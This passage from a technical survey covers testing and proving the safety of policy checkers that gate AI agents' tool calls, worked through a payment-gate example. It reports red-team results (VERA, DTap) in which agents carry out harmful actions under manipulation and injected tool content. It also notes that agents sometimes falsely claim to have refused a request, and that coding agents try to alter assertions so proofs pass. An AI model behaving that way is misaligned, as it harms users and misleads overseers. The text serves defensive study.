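where P(x) is the probability of drawing x. An adversarial search tries to find the largest value of f(x), and P(x) plays no part in it. For F1 under uniform draws, the average over single large unapproved payments is one in 4.3 billion and the maximum is 1. If the invariant must hold against someone who chooses the inputs, the maximum is the relevant number.

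In an overview of testing for safety-critical systems, the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. A tester may want the most likely failure because a simulated environment with enough freedom can nearly always cause some failure. If the simulation lets an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, even a perfect driver will crash, and an engineer learns little from that.

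Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed a method for this and applied it to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They treat the search as a sequential decision problem. The simulation runs one step at a time, and at each step a learning program chooses a disturbance, such as a manoeuvre by the other aircraft. The program receives rewards and gradually learns which choices lead to high totals. There are three kinds of reward:

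- a large fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it ends without one, which is smaller the closer the aircraft came to colliding
- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one gets the highest total. The penalty gives the program something to learn from before it has caused any failure, as the score does in targeted testing.

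For the payment gate, the disturbances could be the bank's replies. Suppose the bank confirms 97% of transfers and refuses 2%, while 0.5% time out before the money moves and 0.5% time out after. The test approves a payment once and attempts it twice. Its score is the sum of the log probabilities of the two replies, plus 100 points for a violation. If the first transfer goes through but its confirmation is lost, and the second is confirmed, the score is 100 + ln 0.005 + ln 0.97, or about 94.7. Losing both confirmations also violates the invariant but scores only 89.4. The search would therefore settle on a single lost confirmation, the version of F2 that the company is most likely to encounter.

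The method needs no access to the program's internal state. Lee and colleagues let the learning program choose random seeds instead of disturbances and replay a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier point. This approach also suits control code running in a deterministic simulation. They describe an extension that runs two versions of a system side by side and searches for failures that occur only in the new one, which could be useful after a change to a policy checker.

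The total probability of failure can be higher than the probability of the most likely failure, because thousands of less likely paths may together add up to more than that one. Like other searches of this kind, the method generally can't prove that failures are absent.

### Adversarial tests of whole agents

When the system under test includes a language model, the disturbances are mostly text, and the searcher is usually another language model. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a search that chooses each test based on earlier results and aims to find as many kinds of failure as possible within a fixed budget. Part of the search looks for new topics, and part explores around failures it has already found. *ProbeAgent* (2026) searches systematically for failures in agents and builds executable tests for those agents.

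VERA is a large safety test of this type. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read about 800 research papers and sort their contents into 124 risk categories, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment, such as email or payments. Combining these produced 39,078 candidate goals, and filtering left 1,600 executable test cases. Each case has a harm to bring about, a starting state for simulated services, and a short program that checks whether the harm occurred.

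A driver, itself a language model, then talks to the agent for up to ten turns and adapts to what the agent does. In the single-channel setting it controls only the user's messages. In the multi-channel setting it can also alter what some tools return, as an attacker might by planting text in a web page. A third, benign setting contains only a legitimate task. Where possible, the checking program examines the final state of the services rather than the agent's account of what it did, because agents sometimes claim to have refused a request after carrying it out.

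| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm achieved, single-channel | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Harm achieved, multi-channel | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Legitimate task completed, benign | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |

These very high success rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues constructed each case so that a particular harm was possible, then gave a persistent opponent ten turns to achieve it. The models were also older than today's best, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Not every framework ran with every model, so the columns don't rank the frameworks fairly. If anything, the counting rule understates the harm, because the checking program runs only when the driver reports success and so misses any harm the driver failed to detect.

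Feng and colleagues interpret the 20-point gap between the benign and single-channel settings as the benefit of adapting to the agent's responses. This isn't convincing because the two rows measure different things. A benign run succeeds only if the agent completes the entire task correctly, whereas an attack needs only one harmful effect, as they note elsewhere. Running the same attacks from a fixed script would have been a better comparison.

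VERA tests the model and the software around it together, so it can't show whether a particular policy checker keeps its invariants. But it does suggest that developers should not rely on the model to filter out bad requests. Testing a policy checker against an attacker is easier than testing a whole agent. An attacker who manipulates the model can affect the checker only through the calls the model makes, so a test that issues those calls directly has at least as much control as any such attacker, without having to persuade the model to make them. A direct test also takes far less computation. It runs in about a millisecond, while the median VERA run used 155,000 input tokens.

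### What a failed search shows

The 3/n bound does not apply when an adversarial search makes a million attempts on the gate and finds nothing. The search chooses each input based on earlier results, so all million attempts may have explored the same unproductive part of the input space. The same dependence on earlier results biases estimates of residual risk from coverage-guided fuzzing.

The result depends heavily on the searcher. A million uniform draws have about a 0.02% chance of hitting F1's exempt account, while a fuzzer that gets feedback after each byte would almost certainly find it in the same number of attempts against the same gate. A report containing only "one million attempts, no violations" therefore omits the most important fact, which is the kind of searcher used. It should also include what the searcher could control, what feedback it received, and whether it had read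 the source code.

A tester can measure the strength of a searcher by planting faults. For example, they could make 100 copies of the gate, each with an exemption for a different random account, and run the search on every copy with the intended budget. If the search finds all 100 exemptions, the 3/n rule does apply, because the planted accounts are independent draws. With 95% confidence, the search finds at least 97% of exemptions of this type. A clean result on the real gate is then strong evidence that it contains no such exemption, but still weak evidence about reused approvals, which the experiment did not cover.

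The strength of a search run by a language model also changes over time. A driver that fails to manipulate an agent this year may succeed next year with a newer model, even if the agent hasn't changed. Such searches are therefore worth repeating when better searchers become available, and the old results are worth keeping as a record of what a particular searcher could not do.

### Turning a biased search into a probability

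In some cases a tester can deliberately favour dangerous inputs and still estimate how often failures would occur in real use. The technique is called importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a biased distribution and gives each one a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in real use / probability of x in the test

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing inputs, divided by the total number of tests. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) include a short proof that this estimate is right on average in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. When testing draws an input more often than real use does, the input's weight shrinks by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

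Suppose every test of the gate approves a payment and attempts it twice, and F2 breaks the approval rule exactly when the bank loses the first confirmation. The real bank loses one confirmation in 1,000, and the test raises this to one in four. About 2,500 of 10,000 tests will fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.25 = 0.004. The estimated failure rate is therefore 2,500 × 0.004 / 10,000 = 0.1%, which is the true rate. The typical error is about 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for ordinary sampling, which would produce only about ten failures.

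A guaranteed upper limit is harder to get, because the standard formulas for counting failures do not apply to weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement. With confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V its sample variance per test, N the number of tests and W the largest possible weight. In the example, the three terms are 0.1%, 0.005% and 0.115%, for a total of 0.22%. This is slightly worse than the 0.17% that ordinary sampling would give with ten failures in 10,000 tests. The last term allows for failures with large weights that the test has not yet seen, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. With a million tests, importance sampling gives the tighter limit.

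Large weights are the main danger. If the test rarely draws an input that is common in real use, a single failure on that input could multiply the estimate many times over. Dietrich and colleagues prevent this by drawing a fixed share of inputs from the real-use distribution and the rest from the region where they expect failures. If half the inputs come from the real-use distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

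Importance sampling is much less helpful when the tests find no failures. With weights of up to 2, 10,000 clean tests support a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 2 × 0.03% = 0.06%, twice the limit from ordinary random testing. The biased half of the tests might find bugs that random testing would miss, but if it finds none, it does not lower this limit.

The method also requires the tester to know both probabilities for every failing input and to be able to draw any input that occurs in real use. A coverage-guided fuzzer does not normally meet these conditions, because the chance that it produces a given input depends on everything it has saved so far. Testers can avoid this problem by searching first and sampling afterwards. Dietrich and colleagues did this with a simulated car that had to brake behind another. They used an adaptive search to map the starting positions and speeds that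 led to collisions, fixed a distribution based on that map, and then drew independent samples from it for the estimate.

A tester could do the same for the gate by using a search to discover that lost confirmations are dangerous, setting their test rate at one in four, and looking up the real rate in the bank's records. The tester couldn't look up a real rate for the conversations that VERA's driver produces, because nobody knows how often real users would have them. Past records also wouldn't help with inputs that an attacker chooses.

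## Bounded exhaustive checking and formal proof

Random tests and searches leave open every input they did not happen to run. Enumeration avoids this problem by running every input up to a certain size. If the payment gate has twelve kinds of event, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 sequences of five events, and one of them triggers F2. Running them all takes about four minutes at a millisecond each, and finds the fault with certainty. The same number of random five-event sequences, N = 248,832, finds it with probability

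1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 0.63

because random draws repeat some sequences and miss others.

Enumeration is a slow way to find this fault. A hundred random sequences of fifty events would probably be enough, because each triggers F2 about 3% of the time even when one of the twelve kinds of event is a stop signal. But if enumeration finds nothing, then no sequence of up to five of these events breaks an invariant, however unlikely the sequence. The five-event runs also cover shorter sequences, because the test checks the invariants after every event.

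Each additional event, however, multiplies the work by twelve. Checking all 430 million sequences of eight events takes five days on one processor core, and checking those of ten events would take about two years. These figures assume a single account and amount. If approval requests and payments can each name one of ten accounts and ten amounts, the twelve kinds of event become 210, and checking even the five-event sequences would take thirteen years.

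Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues measured this growth for an agent with six tools that must send one report to one recipient. Their search covered all sequences of up to six events in 0.8 seconds, but took two and a half minutes for up to eight. It found no violations at four or five events either, but only because the agent couldn't finish the delivery in so few events. Their analyzer labels such a result "vacuous" instead of safe, which is a sensible precaution for any bounded check.

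A checker can avoid much of the growth by merging sequences that lead to the same state. Suppose the gate handles only $1,000 payments to one account, and a person grants at most ten approvals. What can happen next then depends only on the number of approvals, the number marked as used, the spending total, the number of transfers, and whether someone has sent a stop signal. There are at most 11 × 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 29,282 such states. A program that tries every event from every reachable state covers sequences of any length, so its result is a proof for this reduced version of the gate. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) credits Goodenough and colleagues with observing that exhaustive testing can serve as a proof.

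### The small-scope hypothesis

Checking a reduced version is worthwhile if most faults show up in small cases, an idea known as the small-scope hypothesis. A scope is roughly a limit on the number of objects of each kind. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) offers some indirect support. In one experiment, a program generated tests to tell apart sixteen candidate specifications for each of 28 problems. Raising the scope from three to seven slowed the program but did not reduce the number of tests needed. More directly, *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports diminishing benefits from larger scopes in bug-finding experiments in Whiley, a language whose functions can carry their own specifications.

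The hypothesis is an observation about typical bugs, so a clean result at a small scope does not rule out bugs at larger ones. F2 fits the hypothesis well, since one account, one amount and one approval are enough to trigger it. F1 takes only a single payment, but the payment must go to account 3141592653, which a small scope would not include. To find F1 by enumeration, a tester would have to attempt an unapproved $1,000 payment to every account. This would take up to twelve hours on a hundred processor cores, which is a lot of computation for one argument of one call, but feasible.

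Large constants in the code can also push a fault out of scope. For example, it takes at least eleven payments below $1,000 to expose the version of the gate that leaves the new payment out of its limit check. A tester can fix this by shrinking the constant. With a spending limit of $3, two payments of $2 are enough.

### Covering arrays

When inputs are combinations of settings, testers can use a covering array to choose a small number of combinations to test. In a pairwise covering array, every pair of values for any two settings appears together in at least one test. Stronger arrays do the same for triples or larger groups. Ten yes/no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair and twelve can cover every triple.

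A pairwise array is guaranteed to trigger any fault that two particular values are enough to cause, whatever the other settings are. It may miss a fault that requires three or more. The following five tests cover every pair of values across four payment gate settings.

| Test | Payment is $1,000 or more | Payment has one approval | Bank loses the confirmation | Agent retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
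| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but F2 needs a yes in every column, and no test has that. Even an array of eight tests that covers every triple can omit the all-yes combination. With only sixteen combinations, it makes sense to run them all. Covering arrays are more useful when there are far too many combinations to try, such as those of the hooks, modes and rules in a commercial policy checker.

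### Bounded model checking

Enumeration struggles with F1 because it tries account numbers one at a time. Bounded model checking considers all of them at once. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) defines it as determining whether a program can violate a property within an execution of at most k steps. A tool translates every such execution into a logical formula, adds the condition that the property fails, and gives the result to a solver. In the notation of Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, the formula is essentially

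E(τ) and not P(τ)

where E describes the executions τ that the step limit and the model of the environment allow, and P is the property. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every execution the formula describes. As with symbolic execution, the solver can find F1's exempt account immediately.

*Bonsai* (2017) shows that a solver can help find rare inputs. It searches for mistakes in type systems, the rules by which a compiler rejects certain faulty programs. It found bugs in seconds or minutes, including some that were many orders of magnitude harder to reveal with random program generators. Most of its counterexamples were already as small as possible, so they needed no shrinking.

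Developers usually check one function at a time, using a short set-up program that supplies symbolic inputs, states assumptions about them and calls the function. (Confusingly, this program is also called a harness.) Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 such checks in 24 open-source projects. The median set-up program had seven lines, and the median check took 0.62 seconds.

About 54% of the checks set explicit limits on how often loops could repeat, and the largest limit in a check was typically two. Even a limit this low excludes nothing if the tool also confirms that no execution would exceed it, and every project in the study turned on this extra check. But an agent can request payments indefinitely, so the extra check would fail at any limit when applied to the gate's whole sequence of events. A clean result would then guarantee only that no violation occurs within k events, under the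 assumed inputs and bank behaviour.

Mistakes in the set-up program can make a clean result meaningless. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 of these programs. One was supposed to check that a function left a buffer unchanged, but it saved a pointer to the buffer instead of a copy, and so compared the buffer with itself. In another, the order in which C applies its operators let wrong results pass. A third contained an assumption that excluded every input in the case it was supposed to check. All 21 programs with one of these three kinds of error passed.

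Finding a bug can also be much easier than showing that it is gone. Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026), in *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, had a coding agent write set-up programs for three known bugs in curl and libuv, two widely used C projects. The model checker CBMC found all three. When they repeated the exercise on the corrected code, CBMC established safety in one case and returned "unknown" in the other two.

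### Proving the approval rule by induction

A proof by induction has no limit on the number of events. It shows that an invariant holds at the start and that no single event can break it. Consider the approval rule for one account and one amount of $1,000 or more. Let A be the number of approvals that people have granted, T the number of transfers the bank has made, and U the number of approvals that the gate still lists as unused. The rule is

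T ≤ A

Both numbers are zero at the start. But the argument about single events fails, and it would fail even for a correct gate. Suppose T, A and U are all 1. The rule holds, but the gate sees an unused approval and allows another payment, so T becomes 2. A correct gate would never get into this state, but nothing in T ≤ A excludes it. The solution is to prove a stronger statement that does:

T + U ≤ A

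This means the gate does not list an approval as unused once a transfer has used it. Since U can't be negative, the stronger statement implies the original rule. The next step is to check each event.

| Event | Change in T | Change in U | Change in A | Does T + U ≤ A still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person grants an approval | 0 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| A person sends a stop signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
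| The gate denies a payment, or the bank refuses it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The bank times out before moving the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The bank moves the money and confirms | +1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| The bank moves the money, but the confirmation is lost | +1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The proof fails at the lost confirmation (F2). After one approval, A and U are 1 and T is 0. A lost confirmation raises T to 1 and leaves U at 1, so the gate will allow a retry that raises T to 2. This bug is real because the program reaches the starting state after a single approval. A failed step does not always indicate a bug, since it may start from a state that the program never reaches, as in the attempt to prove T ≤ A directly.

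The person writing the proof only had to consider each possible response from the bank once, without having to think of a timeout followed by a retry. But if they had forgotten that confirmations can get lost, the table would have had no row for that case, and the proof would have appeared to succeed.

F1 also prevents the proof from covering every account. When the bank confirms a transfer, U falls only if the payment used an approval. Payments to account 3141592653 can skip the approval check, so T can rise while U stays at zero.

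If the gate instead marks the approval as used before it contacts the bank, and restores it only after a definite refusal, U falls before T can rise. With F1 removed as well, the stronger statement holds after every event. If the bank times out without moving money, this repair leaves a legitimate payment stuck, and T + U ends up one below A. Because of that gap, the statement still holds if the bank makes the transfer an hour after the timeout, as long as it doesn't make it twice.

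The spending limit similarly has to be strengthened to the statement that the amount transferred through the gate is at most its recorded total, which is at most $10,000. The original gate already satisfies this if calls run one at a time. Two concurrent calls could still exceed the limit, and the proof doesn't cover this because it treats each payment as a single event. A proof that covers concurrency would have to split `pay` into smaller steps and consider every way they could interleave.

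### A policy checker with a proved decision procedure

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used one called Lean 4 to build a policy checker for agents. Lean is also a programming language, so they could prove theorems about the same code that makes the decisions.

A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rules. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer having confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks a call outright. LeanGuard allows a call if and only if

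at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no forbid holds, and no error occurs

counting only the rules that apply to that call. The condition about errors matters because missing data could otherwise turn into permission. If a rule allows payments to accounts that are not frozen, for example, a missing account status should not count as "not frozen".

Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring that the agent looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard records each allowed call before the tool runs and keeps the record even if the outcome is unknown. This prevents what happens in F2, where a single-use approval authorizes a second call after a timeout.

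The main theorem states that LeanGuard returns "allow" only if the call and its history satisfy the policy, as interpreted in a separately defined temporal logic, and that the software runs a tool only after LeanGuard allows the call. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that LeanGuard's observations match the real environment and every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard. There is no proof that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the rules from written instructions, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

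Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service tasks, with five fairly small Qwen models. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 state-changing calls that the policy forbids. With LeanGuard they executed none, as the theorem implies. Average task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when denials came with explanations, which was not statistically significant, and to 68.9% when they did not. Success fell most on retail tasks, by about eight points in both cases.

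The other benchmark, DTap, includes both legitimate tasks and attempts to manipulate the agent, either through the user's messages (direct attacks) or through content the agent reads (indirect attacks).

| DTap result | No guard | LeanGuard with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
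| Legitimate tasks completed, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks because the researchers gave them read-only permissions. An agent could look up the customer's records and public data but had no authority to book a trip or place a trade. Completion fell to zero in travel, finance and law. Of the 1,918 legitimate runs that succeeded only without the guard, 992 were medical cases in which LeanGuard had denied the patient's initial registration.

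Attack rates near zero are not very impressive in these conditions, since the agent can't make any bookings, harmful or not. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only set-up overstates the protection. In telecom, direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no loss of legitimate work, but few of those tasks involve changing anything. DTap therefore doesn't test the difficult part of a policy checker's job, which is distinguishing good changes from bad ones. The retail tasks on τ²-bench are probably a better guide to how much legitimate work is lost in doing that.

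In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, none of the tool calls it allowed changed anything. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a manipulated diagnosis, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

### Proofs about policy changes

When developers change a policy, a theorem about the old version may no longer apply. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues use the example of a widened deletion permission to show how a change can block legitimate work. They prove in Lean that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed.

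Their method, simulation, resembles the proof for the gate. Each policy keeps counters of how often the agent has used each permission, and the proof defines a relation between the old policy's counters and the new policy's. The initial counters must be related. Whenever the old policy can charge a call to one of its permissions, the new policy must be able to charge it to one of its own, and the updated counters must be related again. By induction, the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allows, whatever its length. Some changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end of the list, always have such a relation. For others, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the proposal can't produce a false proof.

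The researchers tried this on 51 policy revisions. The method certified all 21 that preserved every old sequence and none of the 30 that did not. Checking a revision took about a tenth of a second. But the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so these results don't show how often the method would succeed on changes developers make in practice. They also certified one change from a real application, which doubled a message quota.

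A certified revision can still be unsafe. In the report-sending task, raising the sending quota from one to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice. Developers therefore need to check the safety invariants separately. The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

### A proof with every call

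*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent itself to prove that each call is safe. The people involved first agree on a contract, a formal statement of what must remain true. In the paper's travel example, the agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send a passport only to the designated consulate. The agent can propose any call but must attach a proof that the call keeps the contract true. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

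Let v be what the agent can currently see, C(s) the statement that state s satisfies the contract, and D(s, s′) the statement that, according to a model of the tool, the call could lead from s to s′. While the contract is active, the agent must prove that for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v:

- at least one state s′ satisfies D(s, s′)
- every such s′ satisfies C

Without the requirement for at least one s′, a call that the model doesn't cover would satisfy the contract trivially.

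This would deal with F2 without a rule about retries. After a timeout, the agent can't see whether the money has moved. A second payment under the same approval is safe only if it hasn't, so the agent would have to ask the bank before it could prove that the payment is safe. But this protection depends on a model of `pay` that includes lost confirmations.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove by induction that the contract holds from the moment it starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. They assume nothing about the agent, but they do assume that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything the real tools can do, that the system starts in a compliant state and stays in one between calls, and that the Airlock runs as specified.

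Unlike LeanGuard, this approach lets the agent take any action it can justify, not just those a policy author anticipated. But an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if the action would be safe. Proving that an action stays within a budget takes only simple arithmetic, but other contracts may require a lot of reasoning about what the agent can't see. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents could find the proofs in time.

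### The cost of proof

The main objection to formal proof used to be the labor it required. *FM-Agent* (2026) gives two examples from before language models did much of the work. Several researchers spent about a year and a half on FSCQ, a verified file system. Using the Anvil framework to build a computer cluster controller and prove it correct took about two and a half person-months, and Anvil's controllers needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code.

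In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to help prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The project took 102 days, including the development of a new proof framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, which would have been impractical to write by hand. Nobody has to read it, because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

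Smaller proofs can be very cheap. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) measures the cost of proving verification conditions, the logical statements that together establish a program's correctness. Model use cost an average of about $0.48 per condition on one benchmark and $1.20 on another, and proving a condition took less than three minutes. Each row of the gate's table is roughly one condition.

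Language models are well suited to writing formal proofs because their mistakes do little damage. As *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out, a model can propose any number of wrong proofs, and the proof assistant will reject them all. But the proof assistant can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that generative AI has changed the effort needed to produce candidate proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them.

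A model that can't prove a statement may also try to change it. Shanmuganathan and colleagues saw their coding agents try to modify assertions that the developers had written. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks after each attempt that the model has not dropped or altered any statement it was supposed to prove. LeanGuard's build process rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, a keyword that Lean accepts in place of a proof.

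These safeguards do not help if the statement they protect is wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore recommends reviewing and testing specifications more carefully than before, including by fuzzing. For a policy checker, most of the human effort should probably now go into this work. LeanGuard's policies for all three τ²-bench domains total only 583 lines, few enough for a person to read closely.

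### Why F3 survives

Suppose a developer has repaired F1 and F2 and completed the proof of the gate. Even though the theorem is true, `schedule_payment` can still empty the account. The proof covers every event in the table, but the table lists only events that involve the gate. T counts only transfers made through `pay`, so it leaves out scheduled transfers.

A bounded model check of `pay` would have the same gap. In Kolyakov and colleagues' study, the median check covered 98% of the code it could reach, but in larger projects the checks together touched a smaller share of the functions. LeanGuard's theorem would not apply to the scheduled transfer, because the call does not pass through the checker. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the agent can act only through the tools listed in the contract. Someone would have to either leave `schedule_payment` off the list or model what it does, and if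 the model were accurate, the agent could not justify an unapproved payment.

Adding `schedule_payment` to the gate's table exposes the fault immediately, because a scheduled transfer raises T by one and leaves U and A unchanged. But a developer who knew to add that row would already have found F3. As with tests, the remedy is to define T to count every transfer out of the company's account. To complete the proof, the developer must then show that only the gate can move money, which depends on who holds the bank credentials, not on the code of `pay`.

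## What proofs leave to testing, and the two compared on the same code

A proof about the payment gate assumes many facts, such as who holds the bank credentials. These assumptions make up the proof's trusted base, and if any of them is wrong, the gate can make a forbidden payment even though the theorem is true. A verified policy checker therefore still needs testing, mostly of what the proof does not cover.

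### The trusted base of a policy checker

Even if a developer repairs F1 and F2 and proves the approval and spending rules, the gate's safety depends on everything in this table.

| Part | What the proof takes for granted | A mistake the proof would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules count every transfer that matters | Nobody counted scheduled transfers (F3) |
| Bank adapter | "Refused" means that no money moved | The adapter reports a server error as a refusal |
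| Tool-call parser | The gate checks the same amount that it sends to the bank | A call contains two amounts; the gate checks one and sends the other |
| Approval records | Only a person can create an approval | The agent can write to the approval database |
| Proof tools and compiler | The tools accept only valid proofs, and the compiled program matches its source | A compiler bug reverses a comparison |
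| Operating system and hardware | Nothing else changes the gate's stored state | The gate restarts and resets the spending total to zero |

The bank adapter, which translates the bank's network replies into replies the gate can process, is probably the riskiest part. Suppose the bank moves $1,000 and its server then crashes, so the adapter receives a general error message and reports "refused". The repaired gate subtracts $1,000 from the spending total and makes the approval available again, so the agent can pay a second time. In the proof's notation, A is 1 but T + U is now 2. This is worse than F2 because the spending total is wrong too. The proof is still correct, because it covers only refusals in which no money moved.

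*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) gives an unusually complete list of assumptions for a working checker. The checker is a gate that accepts or rejects web requests. It copies the user's role, up to eight rules and the request into a 75-byte block, and C code generated from a 245-line specification accepts or rejects the block. A machine-checked proof covers every possible block, so an administrator can edit the rules without a new proof.

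The nine listed assumptions include the proof tools, the C compiler, the processor's byte order, the hardware, and the operating system's start-up code. The code that copies values into the block is also unproved. It contains no conditions or arithmetic, so a person can check it by reading, and the researchers also ran 46 tests. A separate component handles logins. If it mistakenly gives an ordinary user the administrator's role, the gate will correctly apply the administrator's permissions.

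### Where bugs appeared in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers and came with machine-checked proofs. In more than eight months of code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the proved parts, although they looked for them specifically and mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

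Several of the bugs resemble the adapter's mistake. When a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open a file containing its saved state. If the attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as too many open files, the server treated the file as missing and could return results as if earlier operations had never happened. Chapar's servers applied an update twice if the network delivered it twice.

One of the specification bugs is closer to F2. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The system did so anyway, but the researchers changed seven lines to disable this behavior, and the altered version still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. A payment gate with the same gap in its specification could pay twice under one approval and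 still have a valid proof.

Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests the shim layer by duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and injecting operating system errors. It also includes checks for specifications and verification tools. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers designed it after finding those bugs, so this result is a poor guide to how many new ones it would find. One bug it misses is a crash in code generated from a verified program, whose proof did not cover memory use. The code runs out of memory when one server falls more than 500,000 requests behind.

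The components that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines, so testing them thoroughly is practical. For the gate, a tester could run the bank adapter alone against a simulated server that sends every error code, cuts replies short and repeats them. The adapter should report "refused" only if no money has moved.

Compilers provide similar evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs designed to have only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

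CompCert, a C compiler, has machine-checked proofs for much of its translation process. Csmith, a random testing tool, found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proofs did not cover. It also showed that CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the proof's description of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, caught this mistake.

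But after about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimize the code. This result is much more persuasive than most because the same search had found middle-stage bugs in all the other compilers they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proofs to cover more of that code.

### Testing production code against a proved model

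Csmith uses randomized differential testing, which gives the same random input to programs that should behave identically and looks for differences. With three or more compilers, a majority vote usually identifies the faulty one. Few developers would write three policy checkers, but those who prove properties of a simplified model often have both the model and the production code. If the model can run, it can supply the expected answer for any input.

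For the payment gate, the test might look like this.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    steps = random list of operations, with a bank reply for each payment
    model = the proved gate in its starting state
    gate = a new production gate with a simulated bank
    for each step in steps:
        run the step on model and on gate
        if their decisions, approvals or spending totals differ:
            return shrink(steps)
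report "no disagreement found"
```

The generator chooses the bank's replies in advance so that both versions receive the same ones, as in the two-run test for leaks.

Suppose the model is the repaired gate and the production code still contains F2. After an approved $1,000 payment times out, the production gate has an unused approval and the model has none. The test reports this difference after two steps, before any payment is made twice. A test of the approval rule would also need the retry to detect F2.

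If the model never violates an invariant, the production code can violate one only on a run where the two disagree. A violation is therefore no more likely than a disagreement, so when a test finds no disagreements, the 3/n bound on their probability also applies to violations. This holds only if the test compares everything the invariants mention, including the transfers themselves, and draws its inputs independently.

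Differential testing therefore avoids many of the problems caused by weak properties, but not those caused by the generator. A uniform generator still has almost no chance of picking F1's exempt account, and the test can't find F3 if neither the generator nor the model includes `schedule_payment`.

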